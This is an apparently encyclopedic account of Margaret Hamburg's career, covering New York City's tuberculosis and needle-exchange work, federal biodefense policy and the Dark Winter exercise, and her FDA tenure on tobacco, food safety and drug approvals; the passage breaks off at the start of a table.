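# Margaret Hamburg's career in public health, drug regulation and biosecurity

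## How did Margaret Hamburg come to run New York City's health department, and what did she do there?

Margaret Ann "Peggy" Hamburg (born July 12, 1955) is an American physician who ran New York City's health department from 1991 to 1997 and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and much of the food supply, from 2009 to 2015. In between, she worked at the US health department in Washington and then set up the biological program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. She is now co-president of the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of more than 150 academies of science, medicine and engineering.

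| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1986–1988 | Staff, US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion |
| 1989–1990 | Assistant director, National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases |
| 1990–1991 | Deputy health commissioner, New York City |
| 1991–1997 | Health commissioner, New York City (acting from June to December 1991) |
| 1997–2001 | Assistant secretary for planning and evaluation, US Department of Health and Human Services |
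| 2001–2009 | Vice president for biological programs, later senior scientist, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| 2009–2015 | Commissioner, FDA |
| From 2015 | Foreign secretary, National Academy of Medicine (a past post) |
| From 2017 | Three-year term as an officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, including president and chair |
| Current | Co-president, InterAcademy Partnership |

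Hamburg, the daughter of two physicians, graduated from Harvard College in 1977 and Harvard Medical School in 1983, then trained in internal medicine at the New York Hospital–Cornell Medical Center. The National Library of Medicine's short official biography, *Dr. Margaret Hamburg*, lists her early laboratory work in neuroscience at Rockefeller University in 1985 and 1986, and in neuropharmacology, the study of how drugs act on the nervous system, at the National Institute of Mental Health. She joined the federal disease prevention office in 1986. She was assistant director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from 1989 to 1990 and worked mainly on AIDS there.

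Hamburg moved to New York in 1990 as deputy health commissioner. She succeeded Woody Myers as acting commissioner in June 1991 and became commissioner that December, aged 36. She served first under Mayor David Dinkins, and his successor, Rudolph Giuliani, kept her on. The department's work ranged from clinics to environmental health, and it faced a tuberculosis epidemic while short of money.

### Why tuberculosis had returned

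New York recorded 1,307 cases of tuberculosis in 1978, its lowest count up to then. In 1992 it recorded 3,811, or 52 for every 100,000 residents, according to the New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Information Summary* (2001). Hamburg, in *Rebuilding the Public Health Infrastructure* (1993), described the epidemic as "fueled by poverty, homelessness and AIDS". People can carry the tuberculosis bacterium for years without falling ill, but AIDS weakens the immune system, which lets the dormant infection become active disease. A third of the city's tuberculosis patients in 1992 were known to have HIV. Crowded shelters, jails and hospital wards also helped the disease spread, because it travels through the air.

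The city had also let its tuberculosis program weaken. In the CDC's *TB Notes* (2000), Paula Fujiwara and Thomas Frieden, physicians who each directed the program, blame a municipal fiscal crisis and a switch in federal funding to block grants. Staff recorded new cases and started treatment for the patients they could find, but then lost track of many of them. One veteran employee, asked about watching the cases climb each year, told Fujiwara and Frieden, "We thought that's just the way it was." They report that fewer than half of patients citywide finished treatment, and only 11 percent in Central Harlem. Hayward and Coker's *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (2000) gives a less severe citywide figure, with 40 percent failing to finish in 1989, but its figures for the worst neighborhoods are just as bad.

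Unfinished tuberculosis treatment can leave a patient sick and also lead to drug resistance. Anyone with active tuberculosis carries a huge number of bacteria, a few of which have chance mutations that protect them against one drug or another. Doctors prescribe several drugs at once so that a bacterium that survives one is killed by another. The full course takes six months or more, and most patients feel well long before it ends. When someone stops early or takes the pills irregularly, the hardiest bacteria are the most likely to survive and multiply. The next round of treatment then starts with one drug already useless, which makes it easier for resistance to a second to develop. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, treats the link between interrupted treatment and resistance as established.

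Tuberculosis is multidrug-resistant when it resists at least isoniazid and rifampin, the two most important drugs against it. In the early 1990s, treating a case could take two years of daily pills and injections and cost more than $250,000 a year, and about half of the patients died, according to *Asbestos and TB*, a critical article from late 1993 in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

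A patient can also catch a strain that is already resistant. Hayward and Coker attribute the steepest part of the rise mainly to such strains spreading between HIV patients on hospital wards. Later data support this explanation. Munsiff, Bassoff and colleagues (2002), in *Molecular Epidemiology of Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis, New York City, 1995–1997*, reviewed all 241 multidrug-resistant patients from those years and found that 90 percent had no record of earlier treatment, so missed pills could hardly have caused those patients' resistance.

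### Rebuilding the program

In 1991 Karen Brudney, a physician who had documented the collapse of treatment in Harlem, called the health department to say she suspected drug resistance was growing. Frieden, then a federal epidemiologist posted to the department, spent a month surveying the whole city. He found that 19 percent of the tuberculosis cultures he collected were multidrug-resistant. A national survey the same year found a rate of 3 percent, with New York accounting for two thirds of the multidrug-resistant cases.

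Hamburg made Frieden director of the Bureau of Tuberculosis Control. Much of what followed was a fight with the city's own administration. Hiring delays normally ran to months, so the program's doctors and nurses did new employees' medical examinations themselves to speed up the process. Clinics opened in the evenings and on Saturdays, and better billing brought in money. Fujiwara and Frieden write that the program had Hamburg's "crucial and unwavering support".

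The program centered on directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient take each dose. The law requires doctors and laboratories to report suspected cases to the health department. An outreach worker then interviews the patient to identify people who may have caught the infection, so that staff can test them too. The doctor normally starts the patient on four drugs, and laboratory tests show which of them the strain resists. A health worker meets the patient for each dose, every day or several times a week, at a clinic, at home, at work, in a shelter, on a park bench, or wherever else the patient can be found. If the patient misses a meeting, an outreach worker goes looking for them.

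The city also offered patients incentives to continue treatment. *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries* mentions the equivalent of $100 a month for patients with both HIV and tuberculosis who kept to their treatment, and a $25 voucher for people leaving jail who turned up to continue theirs. The city checked the outreach workers' results through a system called cohort review, in which the director personally went through each of the thousands of cases and asked whether the patient had finished treatment.

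### What happened to the case counts

The health department's yearly figures show a steep fall after 1992.

| Year | All cases | Multidrug-resistant cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3,811 | 441 | 200 |
| 1993 | 3,235 | 296 | 166 |
| 1994 | 2,995 | 176 | 133 |
| 1995 | 2,445 | 109 | 94 |
| 1996 | 2,053 | 84 | 67 |
| 1997 | 1,730 | 56 | 55 |

*Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995), a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper with Hamburg among its four authors, analyzed the first two years of the decline. Cases fell 21 percent from 1992 to 1994, while the number of patients in directly observed therapy rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300. Hamburg and her colleagues also checked whether the city had merely stopped finding cases, and found that the reporting system had missed very few. City Journal had quoted experts who put the true number for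 1992 at 7,000 or 8,000.

Their best evidence comes from comparing groups of patients. Cases fell by more than 20 percent among homeless people, people with HIV and patients with multidrug-resistant disease, whose tuberculosis usually comes from a recent infection. Cases rose among elderly and foreign-born people, who more often fall ill from an infection they picked up many years before. One would expect this pattern if the program had reduced person-to-person spread, and a general improvement in the city's health would not easily produce it. The authors mainly credit the fact that more patients completed treatment and more received observed therapy, with infection control in hospitals, shelters and jails as another likely factor.

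The National Library of Medicine reports that New York City's tuberculosis cases fell 46 percent between 1992 and 1997, and that cases of the most resistant strains fell 86 percent. The overall figure is actually the drop by 1996; by the end of 1997, cases had fallen 55 percent. The figure for resistant strains is close to the 87 percent calculated from the yearly counts.

Hamburg seems to deserve some of the credit for this. She chose Frieden and backed him, and Hayward and Coker note that although the need for action was plain in 1987, the city had no clear plan in operation until 1992, her first full year as commissioner. But she also had money that her predecessors had lacked. The tuberculosis budget reached $40 million in 1993, and by 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. Hospitals also changed, and by 1997 the city had 400 isolation rooms with negative air pressure, which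 keeps contaminated air out of the corridor.

The hospital work may deserve more credit than the 1995 paper gave it, at least for the decline in resistant strains. Resistant cases fell much faster than tuberculosis as a whole, and Pennings suggests one reason may be that they were concentrated in the hospitals, shelters and jails where infection control improved. Observed therapy also reduces transmission there by curing patients, so the two effects are difficult to separate. The results of observed therapy also vary from place to place. In Washington, DC, completion rates fell even as its use grew, according to Relias Media's *Not every TB patient needs directly observed therapy to comply*, which quotes the researcher Ronald Bayer's view that much depends on the quality and management of the staff.

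Most of the testimony about Hamburg's role comes from Frieden, her appointee and co-author. City Journal is a useful second source because it was scathing about the city's clinics, yet reported in 1993 that doctors gave both Hamburg and Frieden high marks for reversing years of neglect. Hamburg's role was probably to make the right appointment and protect it, while Frieden and his staff designed and ran the program.

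### Detaining patients who would not finish treatment

Some patients refused treatment or kept abandoning it, and the program's handling of them led to a dispute over civil liberties. Under the old rules, the city could hold patients only while they were contagious, and many stopped taking their medicine on release and relapsed. In the spring of 1992, a health department task force drafted a plan for large-scale detention in secure facilities, which was retracted after heavy criticism. In March 1993, the city revised section 11.47 of its Health Code to let the commissioner order a person to be examined, to complete treatment, to take it under observation or, as the last step, to stay in detention until cured.

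In *City of New York v. Doe* (1994), New York's Appellate Division upheld the city's detention of a woman with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. She argued that the city could protect the public by less restrictive means than a locked hospital ward. The judges unanimously disagreed, finding "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard of proof, that she could not complete 18 to 24 months of treatment outside the hospital. They cited, among other things, her unstable housing and her refusal of repeated offers of voluntary observed therapy. The order they upheld also required the city to return to court within 90 days for permission to keep holding her.

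Gasner, Maw and colleagues (1999), in *The use of legal action in New York City to ensure treatment*, counted how often the city used these powers between April 1993 and April 1995. Of more than 8,000 patients, 304 received an order, and 139 of those orders were for detention. Patients with a history of jail or prison needed orders most often, but 62 percent of them never did. Excluding those who died or moved away, 96 percent of the patients under orders completed treatment. Frieden, Fujiwara and some of their co-authors had run the program they were judging, but the counts are not in dispute.

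Critics are most troubled by the same study's finding that infectious patients were detained for a median of three weeks, while patients who were not infectious were detained for 28. Officials held the second group, who posed no danger to others at the time, because they expected them to stop treatment and become infectious again.

AIDS activists opposed the revision and wanted the city to make care accessible first. City Journal called that position misguided because an epidemic would keep spreading in the meantime, and it found doctors who thought the city too timid for signing only 44 detention orders in 1991 and 1992 combined. Hayward and Coker seem right to take a middle position, that detention is hard to justify where a city does not offer gentler help such as observed therapy. By 1993 New York did offer such help, though unevenly. But all 46 patients whom the city held in one secure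 unit between September 1993 and September 1994 belonged to minority groups, and 70 percent had been homeless at some point. California Healthline's *Tuberculosis* recorded that when the 1999 study appeared, the historian Barron Lerner told reporters the city had done "a terrific job", but that people should feel uneasy when coercion falls mostly on certain members of society. The city closed its detention ward at Goldwater Hospital in December 2001 but kept the legal power to detain patients.

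### Needle exchange

HIV was the other epidemic of Hamburg's years in office, and in New York it spread widely through shared syringes. State law made it a crime to possess a syringe without a prescription. A needle exchange gives people who inject drugs a clean syringe for each used one. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the city's health department had already opened a small trial exchange in November 1988, under Mayor Ed Koch.

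Much of the fierce opposition came from Black New Yorkers whose neighborhoods the drug trade had wrecked. The *Amsterdam News*, a Black newspaper, called for Koch's resignation. Hilton Clark, a councilman from Harlem, spoke of a "genocidal campaign", and Benjamin Ward, the city's Black police chief, compared the plan to the Tuskegee experiments, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. City Limits, a New York magazine, recounts this opposition and reports that Dinkins, for whom Hamburg later worked, closed the needle-exchange trial in one of his first acts as mayor.

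Activists then ran exchanges illegally. By 1992, with Dinkins still in office, some had official status, according to *From ideology to logistics*, a study of how the exchanges were organized. They operated under waivers from the syringe law and with health department funding, according to the New York Times' *Agencies Defend Needle Exchange Programs*. The National Library of Medicine overstates Hamburg's role when it says she "instituted" the programs. The state had the formal authority to approve exchanges, and Rivera (2025), in *Moving the Needle*, a dissertation on the change in policy, gives much of the credit to activists who built alliances and won officials over. Hamburg's department contributed to the reversal, but her personal share in it is unclear.

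The share of the city's drug injectors who had HIV fell from 54 percent in 1990 to 13 percent in 2001. *The syringe gap*, a later study of the syringe exchanges, associates the drop with their approval and growth, but other factors may also have contributed. *A success story*, on HIV prevention in Rhode Island, lists several possible causes of the national decline in new diagnoses among injectors, including better education, the arrival of effective HIV drugs, and the possibility that fewer people were left to infect. The proportion with HIV also falls when infected people die, as many did in the early 1990s. Clean syringes very likely prevented infections in New York, but the drop doesn't show how many.

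Hamburg's work on AIDS led President Bill Clinton to offer her the job of first federal AIDS coordinator in 1993. She was expecting her first child and declined.

### The bioterrorism program

Hamburg's department also started a program to prepare for bioterrorism, the deliberate release of a disease to cause harm. The National Library of Medicine and the InterAcademy Partnership's *Dr. Margaret (Peggy) A. Hamburg* both call it the country's first such public health program. Each mentions it only in a phrase, with no details of its start date, budget, origins or work. The claim to be first may well be true, but both sources are biographical notes, and their wording is so similar that the second adds little support to the first. Biological weapons became a large part of Hamburg's work after Clinton brought her to the federal health department in 1997.

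## What did she do about biological threats between 1997 and 2009?

As assistant secretary for planning and evaluation at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Hamburg headed the health secretary's policy staff, which advises on policy across the department and studies whether its programs work. The job gave her influence but no control over laboratories, clinics or vaccine stores. Her work on bioterrorism is the best documented part of her time there, largely because she explained the department's plans to Congress.

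Biological defense was new to HHS when Clinton launched the first national effort in 1998. His counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, noted in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999) that the health department had joined the national security apparatus for the first time. Clarke acknowledged that many people thought the program exaggerated the threat. They argued that biological weapons were too unpredictable to use, and that the only big weapons program had ended with the Soviet Union.

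In her *Testimony on Bioterrorism* (1999), Hamburg argued to a Senate subcommittee for action against biological attacks. Unlike a bombing, such an attack could go unnoticed at first, because people who breathe in a pathogen feel nothing for days or weeks. By the time they fell ill, they might have scattered across the country. Doctors and nurses would therefore be the first to respond, and hundreds or thousands of people might be infected before anyone understood why. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a five-part strategy: tighter control of dangerous pathogens, better disease surveillance (routinely collecting health data to detect outbreaks early), medical response, a national stockpile of drugs, and research. Congress had provided $158 million for 1999, including $51 million for the stockpile, and President Clinton was asking for $230 million for the following year.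 HHS had also signed contracts with 27 cities to plan for mass casualties and intended to reach 47.

Hamburg presented the strategy and presumably helped shape it, but it is harder to say how much of the initiative was her own work. At another Senate hearing nine days earlier, she introduced four colleagues who had "responsibility for implementing" it, according to the HHS text of her statement. They came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the emergency preparedness office, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health.

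Tommy Thompson, who became health secretary in 2001, criticized what he inherited, telling the Senate in April 2002 that "there was nobody there that actually coordinated our activities", according to Government Executive (2002). Thompson had an interest in making his own reforms look necessary, and he was talking about the secretary's office, not Hamburg's, but his complaint is consistent with an initiative spread over so many parts of the department.

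### Dark Winter

Hamburg left government in 2001 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). That June she took part in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, in which former senior officials acted out the government's response to a smallpox attack. The organizers gave them briefings, memos and mock news reports to base their decisions on. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* lists former senator Sam Nunn as the president and Hamburg as the secretary of health and human services. Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, conceived the exercise, and specialists from Johns Hopkins and the research company ANSER wrote it.

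In the scenario, terrorists secretly release smallpox in shopping centers in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of the people who catch it, and the players had no treatment for it. The disease no longer exists in nature, and the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972. *Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, estimated that about 80 percent of the population was susceptible. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, or one for every 23 people.

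Smallpox vaccine can still protect someone three or four days after exposure, so the players could use ring vaccination, in which health workers trace each patient's contacts and vaccinate only those people. This saves doses, but it fails if the tracers miss someone. Vaccinating whole cities was simpler, but its most generous version would have left only 1.4 million doses. In *Dr. Peggy Hamburg testifies before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee*, her October 2001 account, Hamburg said that the players isolated patients and tried to build a "firewall" of vaccinated people around them. The secretary of defense demanded vaccine for all 2.3 million military personnel. Nunn refused and gave it only to troops on the front lines of the outbreak or in places where another attack seemed likely.

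| Point in the game | State of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2002 | 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected cases in three states |
| December 15, 2002 | Up to 300 dead, with very little vaccine left |
| End, after 13 days | 25 states affected, plus 10 foreign countries by Hamburg's count or 15 by the organizers'; no vaccine left |

The original attack infected about 3,000 people, and those who caught the disease from them were just starting to fall ill when the game stopped. The players heard a forecast that, without effective intervention, cases would multiply tenfold every two to three weeks.

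The organizers concluded that a biological attack could threaten vital national security interests and that the government was poorly organized to manage one. Federal, state and local authorities were poorly coordinated, and neither hospitals nor vaccine makers could handle a surge in demand. The organizers also expected serious problems with press communication and with the ethics and law of quarantine.

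Few people heard about the Dark Winter exercise at first. Just after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. *Unprepared*, Lakoff's book on global health emergencies, describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool that biodefense advocates developed to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood nobody could really measure.

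### Did the scenario exaggerate how fast smallpox spreads?

The main dispute is over the assumption that each patient infects 10 others. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* gives the worst case as three million infected and one million dead. Those figures can be reconstructed by starting with 3,000 patients and assuming three rounds of spread at that rate, which gives three million new cases in the last round, about 30 percent of them fatal. If each patient infects three people instead, the last round has only 81,000 new cases.

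J. Michael Lane, a former director of the CDC's smallpox eradication program, told the magazine that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They could not pass on the virus until symptoms appeared, and by then most felt too ill to get out of bed. Lane also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. The CDC's own modelers used a rate of three infections per patient. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) found that quarantine alone could stop an outbreak that began with 100 people if health workers isolated at least half of the visibly sick each day.

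Supporters of the higher figure pointed to real outbreaks. In 1970, 19 people caught smallpox from a single patient in a hospital in Meschede, Germany, one of them after briefly entering the lobby. The patient had a cough, which is unusual with smallpox and made him much more infectious. In Poland in 1963, 99 people fell ill before the authorities recognized the disease. Before September 11, Hamburg had told a House subcommittee in *Prepared Testimony of Dr. Peggy Hamburg Regarding Biological Weapons Threat* that the assumptions about exposure and transmission were plausible and "even conservative".

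She was probably wrong about that. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* describes the study with the most useful estimate, which is that each patient usually infects four to six people, rising to 10 or 12 in hospitals and among poor, crowded populations. The researchers thought that estimates above 10 relied on unusual outbreaks, while those around two ignored how existing immunity had slowed the spread. A rate of 10 is therefore possible for a while in a bad setting, but too high as a national average. Barrett makes the related criticism that the exercise took key assumptions from a 1972 epidemic in Yugoslavia but largely ignored the poor public health services and social exclusion of Kosovo's Albanians, which had made that epidemic worse.

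The organizers' findings about vaccine supply and muddled authority still hold if the disease spreads more slowly than the exercise assumed. The policy that people drew from the exercise depends more on the assumed rate. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited Dark Winter several times, and the government planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, partly on the basis of such scenarios and models. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers and then only the contacts of patients. The Dark Winter script allowed for serious complications from the vaccine in as many as one person in 5,000. At that rate, the government's plan would have seriously harmed about 2,100 people, and Lane's about eight. The number of people vaccinated was closer to Lane's figure.

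### The Nuclear Threat Initiative takes on biology

Nunn and Hamburg also worked together at NTI, which Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner had founded in 2001. Nunn and Turner co-chaired its board, and Hamburg was its first vice president for biological programs. Nunn and Hamburg therefore had a professional interest in officials taking Dark Winter seriously, though both had worried about biological weapons for years.

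The collapse of the Soviet Union helps explain why the Nuclear Threat Initiative also worked on biological threats. As a senator, Nunn had co-sponsored the 1991 legislation that led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The Soviet Union had also turned smallpox into a weapon, and it left behind laboratories full of dangerous pathogens. Hamburg feared that their underemployed scientists might sell their knowledge to terrorists.

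Hamburg told the Senate in October 2001 that NTI's biological program aimed to improve disease surveillance around the world, help scientists keep dangerous pathogens away from people who might misuse them, and teach doctors and politicians about the threat. NTI also hoped to help the American and Russian governments convert Russian weapons facilities to peaceful work. Most of this was still being planned, and Hamburg described it using the words "seeking", "exploring" and "considering". She said that only government had the leadership and resources to do the job, which left NTI to test ideas and press officials to act.

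Hamburg told Block (*Ways of Killing*, 2002) that before the anthrax letters, people had often called her a crackpot for warning of biological attacks. The letters, mailed in the weeks after September 11, made officials much readier to listen.

### Her case for public health as defense

Hamburg made her argument most fully in *Preparing for and Preventing Bioterrorism*, an essay published in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology in winter 2002. She wrote that a biological attack would look to the authorities like an epidemic, not a "lights and sirens" event. There would be no blast site to cordon off, and investigators might never learn who did it or even whether the outbreak was deliberate. The country therefore needed the things that help with any epidemic: doctors who recognize odd symptoms and know whom to call, laboratories that can identify the cause, health departments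 that trace its spread, and hospitals with room for the sick.

The government should therefore strengthen the existing system rather than build a separate one for terrorism. Hamburg had told both the House and the Senate that the worst time to try out a plan is during a crisis, and that staff respond better with methods they use every day. By her account, only a very small percentage of the roughly $10 billion counterterrorism budget for 2001 supported the core elements of a defense against bioterrorism. She wanted a public health expert on the National Security Council and a large, sustained increase in funding for state and local health departments.

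Hamburg didn't think public health was enough by itself. The Issues in Science and Technology essay also calls for better intelligence, stricter laboratory security, and research jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists. She warned that legitimate research could lead to new weapons, and asked scientists to take the lead in preventing anyone from using modern genetics to create more dangerous organisms. She gave few details of how they should do that without delaying useful work.

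Critics doubted that the danger justified the attention. IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, published an article pointing out that the recent major terrorist attacks had used explosives or, on September 11, aircraft loaded with fuel. Hamburg agreed that a large biological attack was unlikely, but argued that spending on better surveillance and stronger hospitals would save lives in natural outbreaks even if no attack ever came.

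That was also her best reply to the complaint that biodefense takes money from everyday public health. The complaint had some basis. *Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax*, a 2002 account of the CDC's work abroad, reports that threatening letters led countries throughout the world to shift resources from traditional public health to national security. European laboratories tested more than 4,000 such letters in one month. But the paper makes much the same recommendations as Hamburg, and describes better surveillance of natural disease as the most efficient defense for many countries.

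Her answer is weaker for spending that has little everyday use. A health department can use a better laboratory all year, but a store of smallpox vaccine doesn't help a tuberculosis clinic. The stockpile took about a third of the HHS bioterrorism budget in 1999. That year the health secretary also planned to transfer $11 million within the department to prepare more cities for attacks, and Hamburg did not say in her testimony which programs would lose the money. In her 2002 essay she asked for new money, which would avoid such trade-offs only if Congress added it to the ordinary health budget.

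## What did she change at the Food and Drug Administration, and what was she criticised for?

President Barack Obama nominated Hamburg to run the FDA in March 2009, and the Senate confirmed her on May 18 by a unanimous voice vote, according to the FDA's *Margaret Hamburg, M.D*. The agency had a poor reputation at the time. *FDA head to step down, chief scientist taking over* (Perrone and Jalonick, 2015) mentions contaminated blood thinners and salmonella in peanut butter, which led to one of the largest food recalls in US history. A judge had also found that the agency delayed a decision on emergency contraception in 2006 to please the Bush administration.

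The FDA regulates medicines, vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, most food apart from meat and poultry, and, since June 2009, tobacco. American consumers spend more than 20 cents of every dollar on these products, Toni Clarke of Reuters noted in *FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg to Step Down*. A company needs the agency's approval to sell a new drug. Most foods don't need approval, so the FDA relies on standards, inspections and recalls to regulate them.

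The FDA commissioner has limited freedom to act. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2010) makes the health secretary responsible for carrying out the food and drug law "through the Commissioner". The secretary delegates most of this power to the commissioner, who passes much of it on to career scientists, and they decide nearly all drug applications. FDA management rules from before Hamburg's time reserved the secretary's right to approve regulations on "highly significant public issues". The commissioner sets priorities, settles internal disputes and argues for money and new laws.

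### What she set out to do

About a week after her confirmation, Hamburg set out her aims in an essay with her deputy, Joshua Sharfstein, *The FDA as a Public Health Agency* (2009). They wrote that the agency should judge itself by people's health, not only by the number of factories inspected or drugs approved. They blamed the peanut butter outbreak on a dirty plant, but also on the FDA and its partners, who had failed to spot the risk, and on scores of food companies that hadn't properly checked an ingredient they were buying.

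Hamburg and Sharfstein accepted both of the usual complaints about drug approval. The FDA approves most drugs on fairly small studies, so some dangers appear only when many more people take them, but people with fatal diseases can't wait for perfect evidence. A 2007 law allowed the agency to restrict a drug's use when approving it and to require further safety studies. Hamburg and Sharfstein argued that if the FDA could detect problems quickly after approval, it could approve important drugs sooner.

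Hamburg's Shattuck Lecture, *Innovation, Regulation, and the FDA* (2010), also set out a program in regulatory science, which she defined as the science of assessing a product's safety, effectiveness, potency, quality and performance. Examples included a laboratory test that predicts liver or kidney damage before patients take a drug, and a way to test combinations of new drugs against resistant tuberculosis early on. Better tools like these could speed up development without lowering the standard of proof.

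In the lecture, Hamburg also defended the FDA's power to examine evidence before a company makes a medical claim, which drug and tobacco companies were challenging in court as a limit on free speech. Some opponents wanted to rely on scientific journals instead. In response, Hamburg cited a study of 74 antidepressant trials. FDA reviewers, who see the raw data, judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had succeeded. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 apparent successes among 51 published trials, or 94 percent, while FDA reviewers had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive.

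### Tobacco

Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on June 22, 2009, a month after Hamburg took office. Congress had written the law, and her job was to build a regulator for an industry the FDA had never controlled. The FDA's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* lists the main powers. Companies have to disclose their ingredients, and they need the agency's permission to sell a product as less harmful. The FDA can limit nicotine and other ingredients, but it can't cut nicotine to zero or ban a whole class of tobacco products. The law also banned flavored cigarettes, except menthol.

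The agency paid particular attention to shops that sold tobacco to children. The minimum age was then 18 (FDA, *Tobacco Control Act*). By early 2015 the FDA and its state partners had carried out nearly 240,000 inspections and sent retailers more than 12,100 warning letters. These totals come from Hamburg's resignation letter, which Gaffney (2015) reprints in *FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg to Resign Next Month*. The letter does not estimate how many teenagers stopped smoking or never began.

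Her biggest defeat in court was over pictures on cigarette packs. The law required warnings with color images of the harm from smoking, covering the top half of the front and back of each pack. The FDA chose nine images in June 2011 after an online study of 18,000 people compared the illustrated warnings with the same words in the old format. Five tobacco companies sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012) that the images violated the companies' freedom of speech.

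The dispute was about what the FDA had to prove. The majority wanted evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. The agency had conceded that its study, which showed people the images only once, couldn't support firm conclusions about long-term effects. It relied on research from other countries, but the companies pointed out that Canadian smoking rates had not fallen by a statistically significant amount after similar warnings. The FDA replied that its main goal was to inform people of the dangers. When it asked for a rehearing, the FDA noted that another federal appeals court had upheld the warning requirement in the law itself, and that the majority had not discussed five of the nine images. The full court declined to rehear the case, and the agency had not issued replacements by the time Hamburg left.

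Electronic cigarettes also went unregulated for most of her tenure. The 2009 law at first covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. The FDA tried to stop imports of e-cigarettes by treating them as unapproved drug devices, but in December 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it could do this only if the sellers made medical claims. The agency then needed a new rule to regulate them under the tobacco law. It proposed one in 2014 and finalized it in May 2016, as Counter Tobacco reports, more than a year after she left.

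### Preventing contaminated food

The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on January 4, 2011, was meant to stop contamination before anyone fell ill. Before then, the FDA mostly traced outbreaks to their source and, for nearly all foods, could only ask a company to recall its product. The new law requires a food factory to identify what could go wrong, set controls such as a minimum cooking temperature, check that they work and keep records. Importers must verify that their foreign suppliers meet American standards. If a food is likely to cause serious illness or death and the company won't recall it, the FDA can order a recall.

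Hamburg had called for this approach in her 2009 essay, but others did much of the work. She concentrated on drugs and devices and left the food law to a team under her deputy, Michael Taylor, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg Stepping Down in Late March* (2015).

The FDA missed several of Congress's deadlines for the detailed rules, and in 2013 a federal court in California ruled for the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group that had sued over the delay. The agency argued that it needed time to write workable rules for everything from small farms to foreign factories. The main rules were still only proposals in February 2015, so illness rates during her tenure can't measure their effect.

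The FDA made more progress on nutrition and farm antibiotics. It completed rules for calorie counts on chain restaurant menus and took steps against artificial trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. It also persuaded all 26 makers of medically important antibiotics for livestock to stop selling them as a way to make animals grow faster. Farmers could still use the drugs to prevent disease under a veterinarian's supervision. Hamburg wrote in a February 2015 blog post that companies had already withdrawn 31 products.

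### Inspecting factories abroad

Hamburg said in NPR's *FDA Commissioner Hamburg Grappled With Global Challenges* (2015) that, by the end of her tenure, other countries made 40 percent of the finished drugs Americans took and 80 percent of the active ingredients. An inspector could drive to a plant in New Jersey, but visiting one in India or China took planning, travel money and often the host government's cooperation.

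Hamburg added inspectors and overseas offices and worked with foreign regulators on common standards. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 helped by requiring the agency to choose which factories to inspect according to risk, wherever they were. Previously the law had required regular inspections of American drug plants but not of foreign ones. The act also allowed the FDA to keep out drugs from a factory that refused or delayed an inspection.

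Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told NPR that the FDA had been slow to face the shift abroad and that Hamburg's work on it would be a "lasting enormous contribution". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found real but incomplete progress. The share of listed foreign drug plants that the FDA had no record of ever inspecting fell from 64 percent in 2010 to 33 percent, or almost 1,000 plants, in 2016.

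### Did faster drug reviews compromise safety?

The 2012 law also created the breakthrough therapy designation. A company can apply for it when its drug treats a serious condition and early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The FDA then gives the company intensive advice on its trials, involves senior reviewers early and can examine parts of the application as they arrive. The drug must still meet the legal standard for safety and effectiveness.

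Hamburg also wanted makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired, to pay fees for faster reviews. Wilson (2011), in *F.D.A. Chief Backs Fees for Generic Drug Reviews*, reported a backlog of more than 2,000 generic applications. Makers of new drugs had paid such fees since the 1990s, and Congress agreed to extend them to generics in 2012. Critics said that such fees made the agency beholden to the companies it regulated. Hamburg replied that without the fees the FDA could not give the public what it needed.

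In 2014 the agency approved 51 new medicines, the most in almost 20 years. Its main drug center approved 41, and the center that handles vaccines, blood products and similar biological medicines approved 10. Most published comparisons use only the drug center's count, and those vary widely.

| Year | New drugs approved by the main drug center |
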